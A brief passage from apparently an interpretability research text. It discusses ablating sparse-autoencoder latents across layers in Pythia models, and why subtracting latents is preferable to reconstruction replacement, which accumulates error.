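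Removing one latent at one layer may still not be enough. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) ranks latents in two Pythia models by how many later latents descend from them. Removing a single latent had statistically indistinguishable effects whatever its rank, and the effects differed by rank only when the intervention covered several layers together. Such joint interventions should subtract the chosen latents and keep everything else in the residual stream. If researchers instead replaced each layer with its reconstruction, a latent might switch off because of the accumulated error that Poduval and colleagues warn about.
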